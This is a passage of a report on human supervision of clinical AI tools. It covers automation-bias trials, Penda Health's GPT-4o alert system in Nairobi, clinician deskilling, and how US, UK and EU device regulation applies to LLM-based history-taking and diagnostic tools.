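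Checking can work much better when the reviewer knows what the text should contain. The same review reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A garbled drug name in a transcribed note often looks wrong, and someone can compare the note with what the speaker said. But the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study had to think of a diagnosis that was missing from the draft. Careful editing also takes time, and clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes per draft note in simulations covered by the review.

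Biro and colleagues' simulation was small, and no real patient depended on the replies. It also had no group of physicians who wrote their replies without AI, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis unaided. Probably fewer would have, since a physician has to think about the child's symptoms to write a reply without a draft.

The physicians may have done better in the study than they would in practice because so many errors were planted. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, whereas a good tool makes serious errors much less often. The researchers suspected that the physicians had already become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If only one draft in 200 were faulty, a reviewer would have even less reason to expect an error.

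### Physicians given wrong recommendations

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of diagnosis rather than message editing. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate LLM output critically. Each physician could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference works. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

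Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed ones.

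Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the recommendations in the group given flawed advice were sound, so if the errors explain the whole gap between the groups, the loss in the three affected cases was about twice the average loss across all cases.

The design makes it hard to say how much of that loss is automation bias. The comparison group received correct advice, which probably raised its scores. If the physicians who received bad advice would have scored 75% without AI, the errors lowered their scores very little, and most of the gap came from the help they didn't get. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much each effect contributed. The trial does show that physicians with bad advice do worse than physicians with good advice, even after training,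 which is enough to worry a clinic whose tool is sometimes wrong. No replication seems to have appeared yet.

### Penda's alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most patients. These officers have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, and they work without a physician beside them. Penda's AI Consult checks the clinician's work, the reverse of the arrangement in most supervised services, and patients never see its output. The clinician decides whether to heed the AI, and Penda has recorded those decisions over many thousands of real visits.

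*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. When a clinician finishes typing in a field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. GPT-4o replies in under three seconds on average with a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick needs no response, and the clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell. She must acknowledge a red pop-up before she continues, but she can leave her decision unchanged. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They did so in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct.

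From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A visit counted as containing an error if it received one of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale.

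| Step of the visit | Fewer errors with the tool, first month | Fewer errors with the tool, after active coaching began |
|---|---:|---:|
| History | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions for diagnosis and treatment were small enough to be due to chance. Later reductions were statistically significant for all four steps. These are relative reductions, and many errors remained. Raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, as calculated from the published figures. The rates are this high partly because the standards were strict and the notes were thin, so raters couldn't give credit for good care that nobody wrote down. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only modestly more often than they would by chance. OpenAI, which makes the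 underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

**Getting clinicians to act on the alerts.** Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. The software also generated alerts for clinicians without the tool but hid them, so Penda could compare the two groups. At first, the rate was 35–40% in both. Some clinicians didn't see the alerts in time because the software was slow, and others wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicines.

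Penda made the software faster and coached clinicians to type during the visit. It chose a respected colleague at each clinic to help the others, and discussed real cases in which acting on a red alert had helped. It also sent each clinician with the tool their left-in-red rate and their rank among peers, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

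The left-in-red rate is a form of agreement rate, so it counts every override of a red alert against the clinician, even when the alert is wrong. Penda had reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so pressing clinicians to agree more often was probably sensible there. But one clinician complained that the tool flagged injections in red even after the notes recorded that the patient vomited everything and couldn't keep medicine down. If an employer ranks clinicians on red alerts, they have a reason to prescribe tablets in such a case, even though the patient can't keep them down.

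The physician raters judged that a third of the visits whose treatment ended with a green tick still contained a treatment error. A clinician who learns to revise her notes only until the tick appears will leave those errors in place.

### When clinicians override good advice

Some of Penda's patients may have died because nobody acted on a correct alert. In the first month, AI Consult generated several red alerts for an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and recommended that the clinician reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. The infant died. Red alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat also died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The software had generated alerts for this patient but did not show them to the clinician.

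Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured how often clinicians disregard good advice. Their randomized trial ran from April to July 2025 in Penda's 16 clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged how the clinicians responded.

| Panel's finding on 1,000 red alerts | Number |
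|---|---:|
| Alert definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Alert neutral | 40 |
| Alert somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician fully followed the alert | 195 |
| Clinician partly followed it | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Clinician's decision not clinically justified | 716 |

In at least 521 of the unjustified decisions, the clinician followed the alert only partly or not at all. That is the number left if all 195 decisions to follow the alert fully were unjustified. Under-reliance was evidently the main problem. On the panel's judgement, the clinicians would have made far fewer unjustified decisions by following every red alert than by using their discretion.

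That isn't a good argument for removing clinicians' discretion. The panel worked from the records, and a clinician may know things she didn't write down, such as that the patient can't pay for the recommended test. The 42 bad alerts might also do more harm per case than the others do good. Still, these figures count against the common assumption, in defences of supervised use, that a clinician's freedom to override the tool makes patients safer. It does so only if she overrides the tool in the right cases. In Google's simulation, too, the physicians who edited g-AMIE's notes made its diagnoses worse more often than better.

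The trial found no clear benefit for patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

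Clinicians with the tool wrote better records. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with the tool. But the trial found no difference in how well clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. This may be partly because clinicians did not always follow the tool's advice. A clinician can respond to an alert by improving the note without changing the treatment.

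Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, told WEMU about an alert that worked. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, but a yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could examine the boy herself, so she did not have to decide whether to believe the AI. A remote reviewer who only signs a finished note can rarely do that.

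Physicians elsewhere have also left good advice unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 physicians access to an LLM and the rest only conventional resources. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, but the physicians who had it did not do significantly better than those who didn't. They may have doubted its answers, or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. If AMIE names the woman's tablet as a possible cause of her cough, a clinician could likewise dismiss the suggestion after seeing ten viral coughs that week. She may then cough for two more months and have tests she doesn't need.

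### Whether clinicians lose skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations performed without the software, physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

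This is indirect evidence about AI tools that talk to patients, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a different skill from taking a history. The study was also observational, so other changes over those months, such as in which patients were examined without AI, may explain part of the drop. The study still makes it plausible that experienced physicians can lose some skill within months.

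Penda's data suggest the opposite. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that avoid triggering GPT-4o's alerts, which would lower the rate without making them better clinicians. Penda could test this by switching the alerts off for some clinicians and having physicians assess their care.

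The two results may differ because the tools divide the work differently. AI Consult leaves the clinician to take the history and reach a diagnosis, then points out what she missed, as a teacher would. The colonoscopy software searches the image at the same time as the physician, who may come to rely on it to find growths. AMIE takes the history before the clinician has asked anything, so it probably poses a greater risk to clinicians' skills than AI Consult does. The risk is greatest for trainees, who may never learn to take a history from a patient who gives a confusing account if software usually does it for them.

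### Whether approval makes clinicians check less

Clinicians might check a tool's output less carefully because an authority has approved it, even though the authority may have approved it partly because clinicians would check its output. The authority and the clinicians would then each be relying on a check that the other had made less strict.

No experiment seems to have tested this by telling some clinicians that a tool is approved and others that it isn't. The closest is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians. One group saw a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a separate warning signal for each case. This group did better than the group that saw neither, but the trial can't separate the effects of the statement and the signal. An accuracy figure also differs from an approval because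 it reminds clinicians that the tool is sometimes wrong, whereas "approved" may suggest that somebody has already dealt with that problem.

Penda's experience shows that institutions can change how much clinicians rely on a tool. Clinicians left far fewer alerts unresolved when the clinics' leaders vouched for the alerts and coached and ranked the clinicians. Approval from a distant regulator, without coaching or ranking, may have a much weaker effect.

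Relying more on an approved tool can be reasonable if approved tools make fewer errors. In the example with 50 errors, if approval led reviewers to catch only 30% of them instead of half, 35 would remain instead of 25. The approved tool would have to make only about 36 errors for patients to be as safe as before. Whether approval requires that much improvement depends on the regulator. Researchers could cheaply test whether approval makes reviewers catch fewer errors by repeating Biro and colleagues' simulation with the same drafts and telling half of the physicians that a regulator had cleared the tool.

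### What might help

Training alone seems insufficient. The physicians in the trial in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about LLMs and still did much worse with flawed advice. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial did not measure how much it helped compared with no training. Penda's coaching did change behaviour. It gave clinicians repeated feedback on their own decisions for weeks, with the aim of getting them to follow alerts more often. The same method could teach them to override bad advice, if someone first identifies which advice was bad.

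**Showing the AI's reasoning** could help a clinician find a faulty step, but none of these trials compared advice with and without reasons. AI Consult gives a reason with each alert, yet clinicians fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. A reason helps most when the clinician can check it, for example when the tool cites a line of the transcript. Otherwise it is more text from the same model, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. NEJM Clinician calls this kind of vulnerability a "fluency trap".

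A clinic could require the clinician to **record her own diagnosis before she sees the tool's**. This should reduce automation bias by giving her something to compare the advice with. AI Consult comes close to this design, because clinicians enter their thoughts in the record before the alert appears. Research on it found mostly under-reliance. Penda learned in testing that alerts work badly once the clinician has explained the next steps to the patient, because it is uncomfortable to take them back. A clinician who has committed to a view can anchor on it, so a clinic should ask for her view before she has told the patient anything.

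The extra step may also take time. In the first Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and visits with more alerts accounted for much of the difference. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the added time may shrink with practice or better software.

Flagging uncertainty would direct the clinician's attention to the cases that need it most. The obvious way to do this is to use the model's own confidence, but AMIE's confidence did not track its accuracy in the study by Brodeur and colleagues. A wrong list could therefore go unflagged, and the clinician might then check it less carefully than in a service without flags.

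Ratings from other models may provide a better signal. In the behavioural-nudge trial, physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw a warning signal, which showed the average rating of each recommendation by three LLMs from different families as a number and a traffic-light colour. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result for any remedy here, but planted errors may be unusually easy for other LLMs to detect, because the researchers inserted them and the other models had no particular tendency to make the same mistakes. When several models are prone to the same error, they will rate it green, and the physician may then check it less carefully than if she had seen no rating.

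A clinic could also test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a known error into a draft and blocking the message if the reviewer misses it. To detect under-reliance as well, it would need to include correct but surprising advice and count how often reviewers reject it. This takes staff time, and the clinic would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient. But it would learn how many errors its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from agreement rates or surveys of trust.

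## Approval of the tool as a medical device

A clinician who relies on a tool because a regulator has approved it needs to know what the approval covers. Regulators assess a product for the intended use its maker declares, and don't approve the LLM itself. The same LLM can run both a product that counts as a medical device and one that doesn't.

"Approval" can refer to several different legal acts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "clears" most devices and reserves the word "approval" for its strictest route. In Britain and the EU, the maker of a low-risk device itself declares that the device meets the rules. The maker of a riskier device needs a certificate from an independent assessor rather than a government agency. British law calls this assessor an approved body, and EU law calls it a notified body.

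### One tool in four versions

Suppose a company sells a clinic a chat tool and extends it in steps. The first version only books an appointment for the woman with the three-week cough. The second also asks about her cough and her medicines, and gives the clinician a transcript and summary. The third adds a list of possible diagnoses for the clinician, and the fourth also shows that list to the woman.

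| Version | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the visit | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Collects the history | Usually not a device | Usually not a device | Usually not a device |
| Lists diagnoses for the clinician | Not a device if it meets four criteria | Device, often in the lowest class | Device, normally class IIa or higher |
| Tells the patient the diagnoses | Device, though the FDA leaves some simple tools alone | Device, often in the lowest class | Device, normally class IIa or higher |

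The tool usually becomes a device at the fourth step in the US and at the third in the UK and the EU, because American law exempts some software that advises clinicians. British and EU law define a device by its medical purpose, and diagnosis is a medical purpose no matter who reads the result.

The second version is less clear-cut than the table suggests. A tool that records answers and passes them on resembles a form, but AMIE chooses its questions based on its current diagnostic hypotheses, and a summary that reports "no warning signs" is an interpretation of the answers. If the tool tells a patient with chest pain to go to an emergency department, it has also given her a recommendation, even though its maker intended it only to take histories.

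An LLM can also shift from one version to another during a conversation, so a maker can declare the second version and, in some conversations, deliver the fourth. g-AMIE was built to withhold individualized advice, but in a few simulated cases its replies may have contained some. When British regulators tested AI devices with the makers, they found that products built on LLMs began to do things beyond their declared purpose if they had no guardrails.

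### The American exclusion for clinicians' software

Congress created the exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation, which is not binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of that document as reissued on 29 January, sets out four criteria. Software falls outside the definition of a device if its maker intends it to meet all of them:

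1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health care professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or supports such recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

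The third version could meet all four. The woman's symptoms and a single oxygen reading count as medical information, whereas continuous readings from a wearable sensor would form a pattern and make the software a device. One of the FDA's examples is software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to give a clinician a differential diagnosis to revise and finalise. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if it names a single diagnosis when only one is plausible.

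The rules are less certain for urgent care. The FDA would not regulate software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within 24 hours. The agency's 2026 guidance removed most of the language that automatically ruled out software for time-critical decisions, according to the National Law Review. The FDA will still consider time pressure and the degree of automation when it judges whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation.

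The fourth version fails the third criterion because its recommendations go to a patient, even though a clinician will see the same list at the appointment. FDA's *Step 6*, part of an online guide for software makers, confirms that software for patients or caregivers does not qualify. The rule is sensible because a patient can rarely judge why a tool points to her tablet rather than asthma.

The FDA's general software policy, which Innolitics' *2019 FDA Guidance* reproduces, still governs products for patients. Under that policy, the agency does not enforce its device rules against programs that take a user through a checklist of common symptoms, then list possible conditions and advise when to see a clinician. An LLM that conducts an open interview and fits its answer to one patient goes well beyond a checklist, but a company has an incentive to describe its product as a checklist program.

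The fourth criterion is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that clinicians be able to review the software's reasoning. In Biro and colleagues' study, only one of the 20 physicians corrected every error planted in their drafts, although all of them could have. A product can qualify for the exclusion even if the clinicians who use it have no time to review its reasoning. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, software that meets the criteria is exempt from regulation as a device. The FDA then doesn't examine how often its suggestions are wrong.

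The FDA expects general medical information in such software to be accurate, supported by evidence and independently verified. A developer can have an LLM cite a guideline and a line of the transcript for each suggestion, and a clinician can check both. But the suggestion may be based more on the LLM's training text than on the cited guideline, so a clinician who checks the citation has not necessarily reviewed the basis for the suggestion.

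### What the FDA has authorised

In November 2024, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised nearly 1,000 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. *Federal action could unlock AI's power for millions of patients* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the total had passed 1,500 by August 2026.

UpDoc (2026) announced on 25 June that the FDA had cleared its software, which it described as the first medical software to use patient-facing LLMs. In the company's example, the platform detects that the blood glucose of a patient with type 2 diabetes is drifting, adjusts the insulin within limits a physician has approved, orders a follow-up test and records everything. The announcement is a press release, and only the FDA's record of the clearance would confirm which functions it covers.

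An ordinary clearance means that the FDA found the device as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. If UpDoc's clearance was of this kind and really was the first for a patient-facing LLM, the older device cannot have been one. The comparison probably makes sense for insulin doses, where a physician sets the limits and a blood test soon shows whether the dose was right. A tool used to assess a new cough has no such limits, and it may be weeks before anyone learns that its list was wrong.

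The FDA does not seem to have authorised any LLM that interviews patients about a new complaint and tells them the possible diagnoses. A clinic that used AMIE in this way outside a study could not claim the fourth premise of the argument for supervised use, that an authority has approved the tool for this role. A clinic that showed the list of possible diagnoses only to its clinicians might not need authorisation, but the tool would still not have been approved.

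The FDA has been working on rules for such products since at least 2024. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI at its first meeting that November. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) lists the topics as testing before sale, risk management and monitoring afterwards. According to RAPS's *Generative AI*, Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA laboratory division, told the panel that these devices are hard to assess partly because users can type anything and the model can answer anything, which makes an intended use difficult to define. He said the company selling the device often did not make the model inside it. He also cited fabricated statements, models that adapt over time and the lack of suitable test data. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, which FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital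 Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition.

The FDA (2026) then issued a discussion paper on 18 August and invited comments until 19 October. The paper changes no rules, but it outlines a possible "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training. A device would first undergo benchmark tests, and then a clinical study would confirm that it performs as intended. The clinical study matters most for patient-facing tools, because in Bean and colleagues' experiment the models identified conditions far better alone than when members of the public used them. The paper also covers monitoring after sale, the general-purpose models on which many devices are built, and AI agents that act on their own.

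Groups representing health care providers used the consultation to ask the FDA to hold developers responsible for a device's safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Meanwhile, the agency may be loosening its requirements for some products. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a pilot in which medical AI reaches patients before its safety is proven, but this account is second-hand and deserves little weight.

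### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, and its guidance on ambient scribes is the closest available for the second version of the tool. Products that only transcribe or summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not devices under the current rules, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. But a pre-visit tool asks the patient questions itself, whereas a scribe listens while a clinician asks them, so the maker of a pre-visit tool can't assume that the guidance covers it.

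Software that suggests diagnoses is a medical device. Many makers, however, place their AI products in Class I and register them without an outside assessment. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up in September 2025, concluded that regulators therefore know little about the risks and benefits of many such products. Some of these products may need more than self-registration before anyone uses them.

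The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main ones. The MHRA would authorise new AI models in stages. Clinics would first use a model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller permission once the model had performed well. Makers and the MHRA would monitor devices throughout their working life. The MHRA would also gain stronger enforcement powers, and the public would be able to search for a device's safety record.

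The government accepted all 44 on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). This changed no law immediately, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). By spring 2027 the MHRA is to consult on when software counts as a device and which class it belongs to, and to publish a timetable for the rest. A separate health bill would let the government create a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of leaving this to approved bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

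Some of the proposals build on the AI Airlock, the regulatory sandbox that the MHRA started in spring 2024. Regulators and companies use it to test AI devices under the existing rules and find where those rules need to change. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reports that the second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies, including a tool for clinical notes. Applications for a third phase opened on the day the government accepted the recommendations. Companies in the Airlock receive advice and test results, but not permission to market their products.

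**The NHS's own checks.** A British hospital has further duties before it can use the tool. Under the national standard DCB0129, the manufacturer of a health IT system must keep a log of hazards, record how it has reduced the risk from each one, and have a clinical safety officer approve the safety case. DCB0160 places similar duties on the hospital or practice that introduces the system. Buyers also apply the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), which cover clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use. These rules also apply to software that isn't a medical device, so they may be the main safeguard for a tool that only takes patients' histories.

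techUK, a trade association for technology companies, complains that NHS trusts repeat each other's checks and that this delays products which already comply. It wants trusts to be able to reuse an assessment once one of them has made it. That is reasonable for questions with the same answer everywhere, such as how the company encrypts its data. It works less well for hazards that arise in one clinic, for instance when nobody there opens the tool's messages at weekends.

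### The European Union

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I. Both diagnostic versions of the chat tool would therefore normally need a certificate from a notified body. A maker of the fourth version may have trouble defending class IIa, because a patient who is falsely reassured about chest pain can die.

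The AI Act adds to these duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that a notified body must assess, or a safety component of such a device. The maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of its data, keep automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must also show that the system is accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The clinic must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and monitor how the system performs.

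These duties are not yet in force for devices. The Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices. A tool that takes histories and also sorts emergency patients by urgency could therefore be subject to both dates. Meanwhile, the device rules still apply in full.

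According to Arnold & Porter's digest, the European Commission consulted on how to decide which AI systems are high-risk, and the trade association MedTech Europe replied that devices combining written rules with AI face legal uncertainty. Liu and colleagues' flowchart-based triage chatbot combines the two.

### What each route demands and leaves unproved

The same list of diagnoses can face very different scrutiny before a clinic uses it.

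| Route | Who checks beforehand | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| US, excluded software for clinicians | Nobody at the FDA | Nothing to the FDA, but the product must meet the four criteria |
| US, clearance | FDA | The device is as safe and effective as a similar one on the market |
| US, De Novo route for new kinds of device | FDA | Benefits outweigh risks, with controls suited to low or moderate risk |
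| UK, Class I | Nobody outside the company | A technical file and clinical evaluation, which the MHRA can inspect later |
| EU, class IIa or higher | Notified body | A quality system, a technical file and a clinical evaluation |
| NHS safety and buying rules | The hospital or practice | A safety case, data protection and security |

The highest-risk devices in the US need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. Makers using other routes may be able to rely partly on published studies or on evidence about similar products. None of these routes normally requires a trial large enough to detect rare harms, so an approved tool can still cause harms that nobody has yet observed.

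Approval also does not show how the tool performs in a particular clinic. A clinic whose patients speak mainly Spanish and type on old phones would learn little from AMIE's results with English speakers at computers, even if a regulator had accepted them. Haris Shuaib, who heads a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, told the MHRA that performance can change once a system is in routine use.

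Staff behaviour can change results even when the model's advice stays the same. Penda's clinicians left far fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching and faster software, but an assessor who examined only the model's advice would not have detected the improvement. A clinic can find such problems by first running the tool on past cases, then reading every transcript from the first few hundred patients and counting what its clinicians miss.

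The British commission wants contracts to state which risk controls the maker provides and which the clinic has to carry out, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". It also recommends a toolkit to help hospitals judge whether they are ready to use a given product. For note-taking tools that aren't medical devices, the MHRA already tells users to consider for themselves what they need for safe use. A practice with three doctors probably doesn't have the staff to do that, though a large hospital may.

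### When the maker replaces the model

Suppose the fourth version has a certificate and runs on a general-purpose LLM rented from a large developer. A year later, the developer announces it will withdraw that model in three months. The company has to switch models, although its product's name, screens and declared purpose stay the same. AMIE's researchers also switched models mid-study, so such a change is ordinary.

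Under device law, the maker must assess whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, if it could, have the change reviewed before release. Replacing the model surely qualifies, since it can affect every question and every answer. But a full review of each new model could take longer than the model stays on sale. The maker would then have to keep using an outdated model, if its developer allows that, or withdraw the product.

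A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this. The maker describes future changes when it first applies, and the regulator reviews the plan along with the device. In the US, the plan contains a description of the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. If a later change stays within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without a new application. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, the British commission recommended a similar system, with limits on how far an adaptive device may change. The MHRA has promised draft guidance by December 2026. In the EU, the AI Act exempts some changes to a learning system from a new assessment if the maker specified them at the first one.

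For the chat tool, the plan might require testing the new model on the same cases as the old one, including patients who are terse, anxious or vague. One case could be a suicidal patient whose record also contains normal blood tests, because that irrelevant detail stopped ChatGPT Health from showing its crisis message. The plan would also set a maximum rate of under-triage, require physicians to grade a sample of conversations and limit the first release to a few clinics. It would specify when to return to the old model, although the tool's maker can't do this once the model's developer has withdrawn it.

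The tests would have to be large to rule out a small increase in under-triage. Verily's assistant under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases. Suppose its replacement is exactly as good and the company tests each model on a separate set of 406 urgent cases, as many as Verily used. With the usual 95% confidence interval, the company would have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of about five percentage points. For the same chance of ruling out a two-point increase, it would need about 2,500 urgent cases for each model. Testing both models on the same cases would reduce the number of cases needed, by an amount that depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

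It is doubtful whether a plan can cover the replacement of an entire LLM. These plans suit changes whose effects the maker can specify, such as retraining a program that reads X-rays on images from a new scanner. Nobody can list in advance how an unreleased LLM will differ from the current one. The regulator would have to accept the tests as sufficient evidence that the differences don't matter, so the plan's reliability would depend on the quality of the test cases. A plan that allowed only small updates and required a new review for each new model would be safer, but switching models would take longer.

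The device maker may also know little about the model it rents. The MHRA is exploring a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer could give the regulator confidential details that several device makers could then refer to. If developers took part, this would save each maker from collecting the same information. The file wouldn't protect patients if a developer changed a model without telling its customers, but a device maker can guard against that with a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of any change.

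### Whether the rules fit general-purpose models

Those who think current rules suffice can point out that device law regulates products by purpose rather than technology. A false statement that a cough is harmless is as dangerous from a decision tree as from an LLM, and the maker already has to manage that risk. If a product is too open-ended to assess, its maker can narrow it, as UpDoc did by keeping insulin changes within a physician's limits. American law already allows change plans. Stricter rules could also backfire, because, as techUK argues, slow compliance pushes clinicians and patients towards unregulated alternatives. For example, a patient who can't use her clinic's assessed tool may ask a general chatbot that no device regulator has examined.

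One argument against the current rules is that an LLM can serve thousands of purposes, while its maker declares only one. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, says regulators developed the framework largely around products such as hip replacements, stethoscopes and plasters, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. A hip replacement can't take on new uses the way an LLM can. In the commission's call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. The MHRA has acknowledged that the framework is no longer fully fit for purpose.

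Two-thirds of the industry respondents to the same call said that the framework restricts innovation, according to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*. Both complaints can be valid, because the rules can be too slow for a company that wants to update an assessed device and too lax towards one that registers its own product in Class I. The respondents chose to reply, so the percentages don't measure opinion in general, but both problems are visible in the rules themselves.

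The critics have the better argument about open-ended conversation. Current rules can handle a tool with a narrow task, a stable model and output that someone can check against a known answer. They handle open-ended chat tools poorly because a tool's legal status depends so much on what its maker declares, while its risks depend on what it tells patients. The MHRA plans to consult on changes that include a test of intended purpose that takes account of a product's functions, design and context of use. Under that test, a regulator could treat a history-taking tool, regardless of its label, as a diagnostic device if it regularly told patients what was wrong with them.

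## Permission for AI to perform licensed clinical work

Regulatory clearance lets a company sell a device, but does not give anyone the right to diagnose a patient or sign a prescription. In the United States, the states grant that right by licensing physicians and other clinicians. If a tool only drafts a diagnosis for a physician to approve, the physician's licence covers the decision. But if the tool's decision goes straight to a patient or a pharmacy, the software is doing work that the law reserves for licensed people.

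A state that wants to let AI perform licensed clinical work could license the software, or the company behind it, as a new kind of practitioner, though no state seems to have done so yet. A state could also promise not to enforce some of its licensing rules while a company runs a supervised trial, as Utah does.

| Permission | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
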